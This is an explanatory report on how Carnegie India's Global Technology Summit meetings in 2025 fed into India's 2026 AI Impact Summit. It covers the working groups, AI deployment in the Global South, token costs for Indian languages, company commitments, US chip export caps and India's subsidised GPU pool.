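# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit and the making of India's 2026 AI Impact Summit

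## What is the Global Technology Summit, and how did it join India's preparations for the AI summit?

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is a conference on technology and geopolitics that Carnegie India has run since 2016, in recent years in New Delhi. Carnegie India is a think tank, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. It co-hosts the conference with India's Ministry of External Affairs. India was due to host the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global summits on artificial intelligence, in February 2026. At GTS meetings in April and December 2025, officials, company executives and researchers discussed how India should use the summit.

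Carnegie India's overview page for the series, *Global Technology Summit*, calls the GTS an annual event, though its list of editions skips 2024. The eighth edition ran from 4 to 6 December 2023, according to Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023). AI was one of several subjects there, alongside export controls, space, semiconductors and digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems, such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payments, on which others build services.

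The ninth edition followed on 10–12 April 2025 under the theme *Sambhavna*, Hindi for "possibilities". Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri, explained beforehand in a column for ThePrint, *At the Global Technology Summit, realism meets imagination*, that the organisers chose the theme because they would look at the promise of AI and not only at its risks. That choice helps make sense of the recommendations from the April sessions.

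In *Report 2025* (2025), Carnegie India's account of the April meeting, the organisers thank Tata Trusts, an Indian philanthropy, and eleven companies that supported the event as "summit partners": Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, Qualcomm, LinkedIn, Mastercard and Tata Consultancy Services. Most of these companies sell AI models, chips or cloud computing, or build products on them, so they stood to gain or lose from what a host government might say about regulation or access to chips. The "knowledge partners" included the Gates Foundation and the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit.

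Partners also supplied speakers. The programme in Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) lists seven speakers on the panel about the promise of AI. Four worked for partner companies and a fifth came from EkStep. A policy director from Meta sat on the four-person panel about India's AI summit. This is common at policy conferences, and nothing suggests that a partner dictated a conclusion. But the organisers write that this last panel favoured regulation that enables the use of AI over regulation that merely constrains it, and at least one panellist had a commercial interest in that position.

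### The summit that India inherited

The first summit in the global AI series, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom on 1–2 November 2023, focused on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) trace what followed in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection by Carnegie India's own researchers. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and governments called for a network to link the institutes. The Paris summit of February 2025 widened the agenda to public-interest AI, sustainability and access to infrastructure. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its closing statement.

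India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Modi announced there that India would host the next one (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, 2025). It was to be the first in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The government planned it for 19–20 February 2026, but it ran from 16 to 20 February.

Officials organised the summit around three themes, People, Planet and Progress, which they called *sutras*, after the Sanskrit word for an aphorism. Seven working groups, or *chakras*, prepared the outcomes, and their discussions were to feed into the Leaders' Declaration at the end of the summit. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, lists who led the groups.

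| Working group | Indian head | Co-chairing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Secretary, Department for Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities | Switzerland, Nigeria |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Head of data science and AI, IIT Madras (a technical university) | Brazil, Japan |
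| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Secretary, Ministry of Power | France |
| Science | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia |

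According to Singh and colleagues, about 600,000 people attended the AI Impact Summit in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government.

### Four meetings in nine months

The AI summit was a modest part of the April GTS, a large conference with two days of public sessions at a New Delhi hotel. Carnegie India counted ninety-eight speakers and 2,002 people in person, its highest attendance to date. More than 180 people joined eight closed-door discussions. Three items dealt directly with the coming summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which was responsible for the AI summit, gave a keynote on it. A public panel followed, and a closed session was titled "India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact". Much of the remaining programme covered tariffs, space security, nuclear power, drug supply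 chains and DPI, so total attendance is a poor measure of how many people came to advise India on AI.

The Innovation Dialogue of 10–11 December 2025 was smaller and dealt only with AI. Carnegie India (2025) reports over 200 participants in the closed sessions and over 1,200 in the public sessions on the second day. The second figure combines online and in-person attendance, so it is not directly comparable with April's. The first of the four public sessions covered the expected outcomes of the AI summit. In the second, people who had built AI tools for schools, farms and women's health described their work. The third was a conversation with Sunil Wadhwani of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was a panel on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

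Five days later, on 16 December, Carnegie India held a closed-door roundtable in Menlo Park, California, with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another Indian think tank, and its affiliate ORF America. According to ORF America's *The Need for New Deals* (2025), the purpose was "to shape India's approach" to the February summit. The eight themes ranged from specific practical applications of AI to data governance. ORF America names four speakers: Chaudhuri, Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and ORF's president, Samir Saran. All four had also spoken or moderated at the April GTS, so they already knew each other's views, though the roundtable may have brought in new listeners from Silicon Valley.

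*Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists one more joint event. On 14 January 2026, ORF, Carnegie India and India's mission to the United Nations in Geneva held a meeting there on cyber resilience and AI agents. The meeting took place five weeks before the summit and had a narrower subject than the other three events.

### The organisers' reports as evidence

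Most of what is known about the April and December discussions comes from Carnegie India, which wrote a report on each. It condensed sessions of an hour or more into a paragraph or a few takeaways, and usually attributed views to "participants" or "the panel". Readers often cannot tell whether a recommendation came from a minister, a company lobbyist or the founder of a farming start-up, or whether anyone objected. Carnegie India also has a host's ordinary interest in presenting its conference as productive.

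Readers can check some of what is reported from the public sessions, because the programmes name the speakers and Carnegie India put recordings of the April discussions online, but they can check almost nothing from the closed sessions. The December report is also marked confidential and its closed discussions off the record, so any account of that meeting should rely on the public panels and press coverage.

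Press coverage is not fully independent either. Asianet Newsable's *India a pivotal force in shaping inclusive AI for the Global South* (2025) reproduces a report by the news agency ANI on the December event, with quotations from named speakers, which is more than the official summaries offer. However, Carnegie India had listed Asianet, ANI and ThePrint as its media and digital partners for the April conference. Their quotations are useful, but their choice of emphasis deserves more caution.

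### Formal ties to the government's process

According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), the December meeting was an official pre-summit event, and the Ministry of External Affairs again co-hosted it. An official from the ministry gave the opening remarks. A director of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme for building up AI in India, then spoke by video link on the summit's priorities.

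The first public panel included two of the seven working group heads. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog led the group on economic growth and social good, and Saurabh Garg, secretary of the statistics ministry, led the one on democratizing AI resources. Their subjects were the closest of the seven to the Dialogue's focus on use cases and compute. The panel also included Marisa Gerards, ambassador of the Netherlands, which co-chaired Ghosh's group.

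Carnegie India also says it wants the Dialogue to contribute to a "shared grammar" that could inform the groups' zero drafts, the first full texts that negotiators circulate for comment. It says some of the ideas "could translate into outcomes", which expresses a hope for influence rather than reporting it.

Pre-summit status was also common. The government's account, as reported in The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, lists about 300 pre-summit events, consultations with more than 500 organisations, over 600 responses from citizens, and brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. More than 100 countries were taking part in the working groups by early February, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office.

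Other institutions also had good access. ORF alone counted twenty-two events, two of them in partnership with the Ministry of External Affairs. Yadav and colleagues expected insights from these events to contribute to the Leaders' Declaration, a claim similar to Carnegie India's and perhaps stronger. On 11 December, the same day as the Dialogue's public panels, a centre at IIT Madras held its own conclave on safe and trusted AI, and the head of the working group on that subject came from the same university. Carnegie India stood out for combining a ministry as co-host, two working group heads on one stage, and an earlier meeting in April, before most of the official structures existed.

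### Which came first

The government opened a public consultation on 6 June 2025, eight weeks after the April GTS. The announcement, MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), already described the summit as a shift from action to measurable impact. Carnegie India's closed session in April had nearly the same phrase as its title, but there is little evidence that the government borrowed it. Krishnan's keynote at the same conference also described a move towards tangible results, so either side could have taken the idea from the other. Anyone could also have easily come up with "from action to impact", since the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit.

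Among the working groups, Democratizing AI Resources has the best-documented start. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) sets the first meeting for 6 November 2025 and includes the group's priorities and deliverables on the agenda. Delegates had until 13 November to send written comments on an issue note, which already covered shared compute hubs, pooled infrastructure, and wider access to datasets and models. The Innovation Dialogue took place a month later, so it cannot have put those subjects on the group's agenda.

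It could still have affected the drafting. The same group met in Bhubaneswar on 18 December, a week after the Dialogue, with Egypt as co-chair, according to *Odisha Hosts Key AI Summit* (2025). Ghosh's group held a hybrid meeting in Lucknow on 12 January, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026). IndiaAI's official page, *Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency*, gives a tentative date later that month for another group. The Carnegie Endowment's notes to a podcast on the democratizing group attribute the group's agenda to consultations, bilateral discussions and outreach beyond official channels. That description could include Carnegie India's meetings, but also many others.

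The finished documents appeared much later. One was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to AI resources. Politico reported on plans for a charter on 15 February 2026, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The opening session on the summit's third day covered the groups' main deliverables, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026).

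Some of the proposals became public before that, at the Innovation Dialogue. Carnegie India reports that the planned deliverables discussed at the 11 December panel with Ghosh and Garg included a repository of successful AI projects (in substance a forerunner of the summit's Global AI Impact Commons) and a platform for finding and accessing compute. The audience was at least partly hearing about work already under way, so when an idea appears in both the Dialogue's public sessions and the February documents, the working group may have brought it to the meeting.

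## What did speakers want the summit to do for people in the Global South?

Rudra Chaudhuri, Carnegie India's director, summarized the argument on 11 December 2025, saying that discussion in the United States and China often focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, whereas India cares about what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students. ANI's *India's Approach to AI Rooted in Public Benefit Rather Than Fear-Driven Regulation* (2025) reports these remarks and his example of a service that already advises 16 million Indian farmers on their crops in 19 or 20 languages.

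Speakers at both GTS meetings wanted governments to judge a summit by what AI does for people in the Global South, and they wanted poorer countries to help set the summit's agenda. Either demand can be met without the other, though most speakers treated them as one. A crop-advice service may help Kenyan farmers even if Kenya had no say in its design, and a country can co-chair a working group without any benefit to its farmers.

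### What "impact" meant in April

S. Krishnan gave the government's view in a keynote on 12 April 2025. According to Carnegie India, he called for a summit that would show off innovation, help start-ups, tackle the cost of compute and the shortage of skilled people, and let countries share accounts of AI that had worked. This last idea closely resembles the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of such accounts that the government launched ten months later.

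Krishnan also said that India wanted to "take a leadership position on behalf of the global south", according to ANI. That is slightly at odds with a programme of inclusion, because a country that leads on behalf of others still chooses what to ask for them.

Krishnan was wary of headline investment figures. ThePrint's *'Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race'* (2025) quotes him as saying, "If you chase investment numbers, you won't get enough conversions," and promising real commitments and measurable impact. The February summit did not quite follow that approach. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reported that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. Nolan also wrote that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic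 gathering.

After the keynote, Krishnan joined a panel called "India's AI Summit: The Road Ahead". The other speakers were Sunil Abraham of Meta, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs. They advised India to leave some AI problems alone and choose sectors where it could show results. Verdier, whose country had just hosted the previous summit, warned that innovation alone does not guarantee progress, and argued that governments have to steer AI towards "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education.

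The panel wanted African countries to take part, yet none of its four speakers represented an African government or organisation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, had made the same case for inclusion in a video message the day before, saying that separate national approaches could marginalise the Global South. He also asked for investment in local skills, data and infrastructure.

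Carnegie India also published a summary of the closed brainstorming session, "From Action to Impact". Participants picked five areas for the summit:

- AI that directly benefits agriculture, education and health
- ways to finance such work over the long term
- fair access to technology under export controls
- governance built around dignity, development and real-world results
- continuity with the commitments of earlier summits

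Speakers also wanted small firms and people from outside India's biggest cities to take part. The list is sensible, but the summary includes no target or test for any item.

In *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat*, a Carnegie India podcast (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), Debjani Ghosh recalled that nearly everyone in her working group's early discussions meant something different by "impact". Without a shared definition, she said, someone could run a pilot and call that impact.

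### Why pilots stall

By December the plans were more concrete. Carnegie India reports that the public outcomes panel, with Ghosh, Saurabh Garg and the Dutch ambassador, argued that the Global South would gain more from solutions fitted to local conditions than from frontier research. The panellists discussed the collection of successful projects, international recognition for the best of them, multilingual datasets, and specialised models that can run on phones and other local devices. They also wanted a measure of impact that would mean the same thing in every country.

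Ghosh has since distanced herself from part of this. In the July 2026 podcast, she called the choice between frontier research and spreading existing AI "the wrong debate". She thinks India needs both, because a foreign supplier could one day cut off models that hospitals and schools had come to rely on. That is a reasonable worry for India, but many of the countries it hoped to speak for could not afford both.

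The practitioners' panel that followed was the most informative session on how AI reaches people. Its speakers came from Letrus, a Brazilian company that helps pupils with their writing; DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company that detects crop disease; YeneHealth, an Ethiopian women's health company; and Jacaranda Health, which works with mothers in Kenya.

Benjamin Mwalimu, Jacaranda's head of technology, described its service to ANI (2025). Women send questions about pregnancy by text message. The system picks out signs of danger and alerts trained staff, who advise the woman on getting care. Jacaranda also tells local governments about gaps in their clinics, such as missing beds or curtains. The AI is only one part of this work, which also needs people to staff the help desk and someone to buy the beds.

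According to Carnegie India, the panellists said pilots stalled more because the tools had to work inside government systems not designed for them than because the models performed badly. Procurement rules did not suit the tools, ministries controlled the data, frontline staff had little spare capacity, and services followed rigid routines. Cloud credits could pay for an early experiment, but long-term use depended on who would pay the recurring bill.

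Founders have an incentive to blame the buyer rather than the product, and the panel included no procurement official to answer them. But Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of Infosys and founding chairman of the authority behind Aadhaar, shared their view. He had told the April meeting that scattered data and the need to keep the public's trust made AI hard to introduce in government.

In the next session, Sunil Wadhwani said that the technical model is only 30 percent of the solution and that the other 70 percent is getting it to people and into use. A tool has to fit what a health worker or primary school teacher already does each day, and work with a poor connection and in the local language. The figure is a rule of thumb from someone who funds and builds such tools, and Carnegie India's account gives no calculation behind it.

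Wadhwani was more optimistic than the practitioners about how quickly tools could spread. According to Carnegie India's report on the conversation, a tool connected to a national health database could reach hundreds of millions of people instantly. The practitioners had described a slow process of approvals, budgets and changed routines. India can build on Aadhaar and UPI, but a country without such systems would have to create them first, and connecting a tool to a database does not give nurses more time.

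### Why the same sentence costs more in Hindi

Participants in an April workshop on farming wanted AI tools that worked in several local languages and did not raise farmers' production costs. Those two requests are hard to meet together because of how language models process text.

A model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Developers set the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before they train the model. They usually build it with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the sequences it finds most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, most merges produce pieces of English, so common English words become single tokens while Hindi words break into several.

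The word "farmer" is probably one token in a large vocabulary. Its Hindi equivalent, किसान (*kisan*), has five characters in Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts. The usual storage format uses three bytes for each character, or 15 in all. A tokeniser that works on bytes needs 15 tokens for the word if it has learned no part of it, five if it has learned only the individual characters, and one if it has learned the whole word.

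When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that the same short greeting took 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi with its older tokeniser, and 24 and 31 with the new one. Providers generally charge by the token, so the older tokeniser made the Hindi version more than three times as expensive.

Nilekani said in April that AI would succeed in India only at "one rupee per inference", that is, per request to a model. As an invented example, suppose a farmer's exchange with an advice service uses 2,000 tokens in English, including the instructions and reference material the model reads, and the provider charges 300 rupees per million tokens. The exchange would cost 0.60 rupees in English. If Hindi needed the same proportion of extra tokens as in OpenAI's greeting, the same exchange would cost about 2 rupees with the older tokeniser and 0.78 with the newer one. The choice of tokeniser,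 which developers make before training, can therefore determine whether a service costs more or less than Nilekani's one rupee. More tokens also take longer to generate and use up more of the text a model can handle at once.

### What the companies promised

Making AI cheaper to use in Hindi does not guarantee good answers in Hindi. On 19 February 2026, the government announced two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, one of which deals with quality. The companies that made them include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*.

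The companies agreed to strengthen their testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. They did not promise a minimum standard or an equal price, so a company could keep its commitment and still sell a model that answers badly in Marathi.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the promise as "a massive step forward" but doubted the tests that companies use. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate tests from English, which can miss what people need to know. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in the West, for example, so a translated health test may contain few of the questions Indian patients would ask about it. Bhatia and colleagues want tests designed with help from local speakers and subject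 experts, evaluators whom the companies do not choose, and regular publication of the results.

In the other commitment, companies agreed to publish statistics from anonymised data on how people use AI, either directly or through collaborations (Kumar, 2026). India's IT ministry said that this would help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The commitment is relevant to Wadhwani's warning in December that AI was automating entry-level work in law, accounting and coding faster than new jobs appeared. But usage data cover only people who use AI, so they leave out a farmer without access, and they do not directly show who lost a job or never got one.

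The largest companies did not have to change much to comply. Since February 2025, Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use its models, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September.

Follow-up has been the weak point. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out in March that the summit created no means of enforcement. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomed the emphasis on usage data and called for standardised monitoring. In late April, Bhatia and colleagues warned that the promises could become a "box-checking exercise". Without a common reporting format or an independent checker, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company tests more languages because of the summit or would have done so anyway. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, is the obvious occasion for companies to report.

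### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Commons comes closest to what speakers had asked for in April and December. It is a voluntary platform where countries share examples of AI that has worked, so that others can copy them. It opened at the summit with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries. Ghosh said her working group had to be very selective because many submissions described an innovation rather than an impact.

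Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit that makes software for courts, illustrates what an entry needs to contain. Its chief executive, Utkarsh Saxena, attended the December meeting. An account of its work would begin with the problem. Indian judges deal with 50 to 100 cases a day, according to Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), and manual transcription takes up time that courts could spend on hearings. On MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, Adalat AI adds that vulnerable people suffer most from repeated hearings and long detention before trial.

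Adalat AI's software transcribes testimony in several Indian languages, recognises legal terms, helps judges manage their caseload and sends case updates to citizens by WhatsApp. To make the tool usable, lawyers on its staff train courts in basic digital skills as well as in the software, and the system runs on servers in India to meet security requirements. A justice ministry in Kenya could borrow the training plan and perhaps the case-management design, but it would need speech data from its own courts and its own hosting.

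The result is the hardest part to document. New Kerala's *How AI is Fighting India's Court Backlogs* (2025) reports that Saxena said the software had reached 4,000 courtrooms and increased the number of cases courts get through. Reaching courtrooms does not by itself meet Ghosh's definition of impact, which requires a specific improvement in people's lives. For a court, that might mean shorter cases or less time in detention, ideally compared with similar courts without the software.

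Ghosh proposed judging the Commons itself in a similar way, by how many countries adopt a story in their own communities and how many contribute stories and lessons in return. In July 2026, she gave no figures for either. She said her team was still trying to make sure countries understood what the Commons was and how it could help, which suggests that countries had adopted few stories by then.

Keeping the Commons up to date is an unsolved problem. An entry may become outdated if a supplier changes its model or a ministry ends a contract, and a government that volunteered a success story has little reason to correct it. The December panel had discussed a consortium that would outlast the summit. Ghosh answered in July that the Commons would grow if countries saw value in it, which is true but leaves open who would check the old entries.

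A collection of successes can also mislead. Suppose twenty districts try a tutoring tool and three still use it after the grant runs out. If the Commons includes only those three, an education ministry will see three successes out of three, though a new district's odds may be closer to three in twenty. Strict selection keeps out weak claims but doesn't show how many attempts failed. Ghosh wants to spare countries the hardship others went through in learning what to do, and the failed pilots that practitioners described in December would be at least as useful for that as the successes.

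### Who had a say

Outside critics questioned whose views counted. Bhatia and colleagues argue that decisions about language models are still made mostly in the Global North, in settings that governments or companies control, and that companies consult outside experts sporadically and often as an afterthought. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Nolan that the photo opportunities made the summit look like an event about Silicon Valley's impact in India. Away from the cameras, however, Surman saw real demand for open-source and culturally tailored AI.

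Participants at one of the summit events held by IT for Change, an Indian civil-society group, went beyond harmful uses and ways of reducing risk to ask what political, economic and ecological conditions AI must meet to be compatible with human rights (IT for Change, 2026). This is a serious challenge to a programme of use cases, because a crop-advice service can raise a farmer's yield without giving the farmer any control over the data it collects.

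The GTS meetings had a milder version of the same problem. In December, founders and managers from Brazil, Morocco, Ethiopia and Kenya described their work, while two Indian officials and a Dutch ambassador presented the expected outcomes.

The organisers can fairly reply that five of the seven working groups had a co-chair from Africa, Latin America or developing Asia. Ghosh also said that every country in her group agreed on the approach. Bhatia's group and IT for Change, both critics of the summit, held events around it. Bhatia and colleagues credit the language commitment to years of work by researchers and civil-society advocates. Ghosh described the Commons as "country-sourced". Governments did supply the stories, but her working group decided which of them counted as impact.

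## How did they propose to widen access to computing power?

The services that practitioners described in December 2025 all run on chips that someone has to buy, power and maintain, and most of the world's AI chips are in two countries. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the dataset that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China had another 15 percent. The dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even if they are far off, most countries have very little.

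India is better placed than most developing countries but is still short of computing power. It hosts nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has 3 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026).

Speakers at the GTS meetings worried about the price of compute and about who controls it. A start-up may be unable to afford compute, and a government may fear that a foreign company or state will cut off the supply. Subsidies can make compute affordable, but they don't prevent a cutoff.

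### The American export caps

In April 2025, the urgent issue was control over access to computing power. That January, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department had issued its AI Diffusion Rules, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without a national limit, while China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. India and most other countries were in the middle group, where each faced a default cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, though small orders did not count towards the cap and approved data-centre operators could import more.

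At the April GTS, Indian and American officials discussed the rules informally with companies, lawyers and researchers, in a format known as a Track 1.5 dialogue. Carnegie India reports that participants thought the rules were holding back AI infrastructure in India. They recommended reworking the GPU caps and simplifying the procedures while keeping the security aims.

In a public session, a speaker said that Washington had mainly wanted to stop China from getting advanced computing through third countries. It was also concerned about subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf, the speaker said, but was not trying to slow India down. That may well be true, but an Indian data-centre company would have faced the same limit whatever the motive.

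The dispute ended on 13 May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rules, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect. Chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments had objected for months, so the GTS dialogue deserves at most a small share of the credit. India escaped the caps, but a later administration could write new ones.

Participants in the dialogue also wanted the two countries to promote American open-weight models together and Washington to keep export controls off them. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. The January rules had exempted such models and covered only the weights of the most advanced closed ones. The speaker in the public session said there were no plans to control open-weight models, and recommended Llama, made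 by conference sponsor Meta, as an alternative to the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had a panel of its own. Its speakers took the company's success as evidence that a team with a limited budget and constrained compute could build a competitive model. The resulting advice was for India to expand its domestic compute and back promising start-ups from an early stage, as China does with its "national champions". (Carnegie India printed this advice under the heading for a cybersecurity session and the cybersecurity advice under DeepSeek's, evidently by mistake.)

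DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 high-end Nvidia GPUs for about 2.8 million GPU-hours, not counting earlier research and experiments. That was limited computing power by American standards, but far more than a start-up in Nairobi or Lucknow could rent.

### Owning compute or sharing it

The Innovation Dialogue's public panel on compute brought together Shikoh Gitau, chief executive of the Kenyan company Qhala; Raymond Ononiwu, founder of Horus Labs; and Raghu Dharmaraju, who runs ARTPARK, a technology centre at the Indian Institute of Science. Carnegie India's account of the session contains two arguments that are in tension.

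One proposal is that every country should make compute a national priority. Countries that fail to build their own infrastructure risk becoming permanent consumers of other people's models, laws and priorities. The other is that governments should first ask "why compute?" and buy only what their intended uses require. Many applications do not need the largest model or the highest accuracy, and much of their value comes from people and processes outside the AI.

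The second argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it, which engineers call inference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token processed. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion operations, or about 8.4 × 10²².
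- A 500-token exchange with a user takes 2 × 7 billion × 500 operations, or about 7 × 10¹².

Training therefore uses as much computation as 12 billion exchanges. A country that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. It also needs simpler hardware, because training requires many GPUs to work together for days or weeks, while separate machines can handle separate requests.

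The panel discussed several ways to reduce the cost further. A service can store its answers to common questions and reuse them (caching). Developers can also compress a model, usually with some loss of quality. The 7-billion-parameter model fills 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good phone can hold. Running the model on a phone or other local device also helps where the connection is poor. For those who still need to rent GPUs, the panel suggested "sachet-style" access, named after the single-use packets in which Indian shops sell shampoo. This would let hobbyists and start-ups buy very small amounts.

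For most poorer countries, the second argument is the better guide to spending. Owning a large training cluster would not make them independent, because they would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia or one of a few other companies. But they have strong reasons to want some local capacity. A court may be unable to send testimony abroad, and a country whose languages foreign developers neglect may need to adapt models itself. Inference can also become expensive when millions of people use a service, particularly with newer models that generate long chains of reasoning before answering.

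Governments can share computing power within a country as well as between countries. In September 2026, the Indian state of Gujarat opened a common GPU service to its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

### India's subsidised GPUs

India's national scheme works on the same principle at a larger scale. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, private companies bid to supply GPU time at an hourly price. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply to use it, and the government pays part of the bill.

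The pool grew quickly at first. S. Krishnan told the April 2025 GTS that the mission had deployed 15,000 GPUs. By the end of May it had more than 34,000, according to Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*. Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026) put the total in February 2026 at 38,000, available at 65 rupees an hour, and reported that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised another 20,000 within weeks.

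Targets for the GPU pool grew faster than the pool itself. TelecomLive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* (2026) mentions separate orders for another 40,000 GPUs, which would have brought the total to 98,000. The head of the IndiaAI Mission expected the next phase of research to need more than 100,000, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity*. On 27 February, a week after the summit closed, Vaishnaw raised the target to at least 200,000, according to Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission* (2026).

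With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no sign that the pool has reached 100,000 GPUs. The latest bidding round was for only 10,000. By October, an official was saying in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

In August the government told parliament that it had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running around the clock would supply that many hours in a little over ten days. The total may exclude GPUs reserved for companies building large Indian models, which would be among the heaviest users, so actual use could be considerably higher. Still, these figures, too, suggest that chips were not in short supply. They fit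 better with what practitioners said in December, that procurement, budgets and staff time stopped pilots from growing.

Weak demand hurts suppliers, who bought the chips expecting customers. Under the ministry's new terms for the latest round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from winning bidders and pass it on to applicants. The ministry has also accepted the industry's request to let suppliers sell anywhere in the world. An Ethiopian company, for example, could rent an Indian GPU, but at a commercial rate, because officials do not want suppliers to resell at prices that Indian taxpayers subsidise.

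### What one rupee buys

In his April keynote, "AI: A Reality Check", Nandan Nilekani gave a target of one rupee per inference, which can be compared with these rents. He also argued that people judge AI's errors more harshly than those of earlier technologies because they are handing it decisions that humans used to make. He therefore recommended narrow uses that add to people's skills.

The rental cost per request is the hourly price of a GPU times the number of GPUs the model needs, divided by the number of requests they handle in an hour. One GPU rented at 65 rupees an hour has to handle 65 requests an hour, or one every 55 seconds, to meet Nilekani's target.

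That is easy for a busy service. Suppose a small model on one GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and an average answer has 300 tokens. It could give 12,000 answers an hour, each costing about half a paisa (0.005 rupees). If only ten farmers wrote in during an hour at night, each answer would cost 6.50 rupees. How busy the GPU is matters more than a moderate difference in rent. This is a good argument for sharing, because a school service and a farm service with different peak hours can keep the same machine busy.

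The 65 rupees also leaves out part of the cost. Business Standard reported that the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees an hour after three rounds of bidding, so the public pays roughly 50. Without the subsidy, the GPU would need 115 requests an hour. A large model that runs across eight GPUs would need 520 even at the subsidised price. The 65 rupees is evidently an average, because the lowest bid for an Nvidia H100, one of the better chips in the pool, was about 140.

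Renting GPUs is also only one of a provider's costs. Nilekani expected Indians to use AI mostly by speaking into their phones, which adds the cost of converting speech to text and back. A provider also has to pay engineers, send messages and check answers, and a service such as Jacaranda's needs staff who can respond when the system flags a danger sign. Cheap GPUs make it possible to compute an answer for one rupee, but the whole service would probably cost more.

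### Guaranteed access to foreign models

Instead of renting GPUs, many services will send requests to a company such as OpenAI or Google and pay for each answer, so they depend on that company continuing to serve them. At the Menlo Park roundtable on 16 December 2025, participants discussed what they called model assurance, a guarantee that countries will keep access to models regardless of geopolitics. ORF America describes this as a practical concern about sovereignty.

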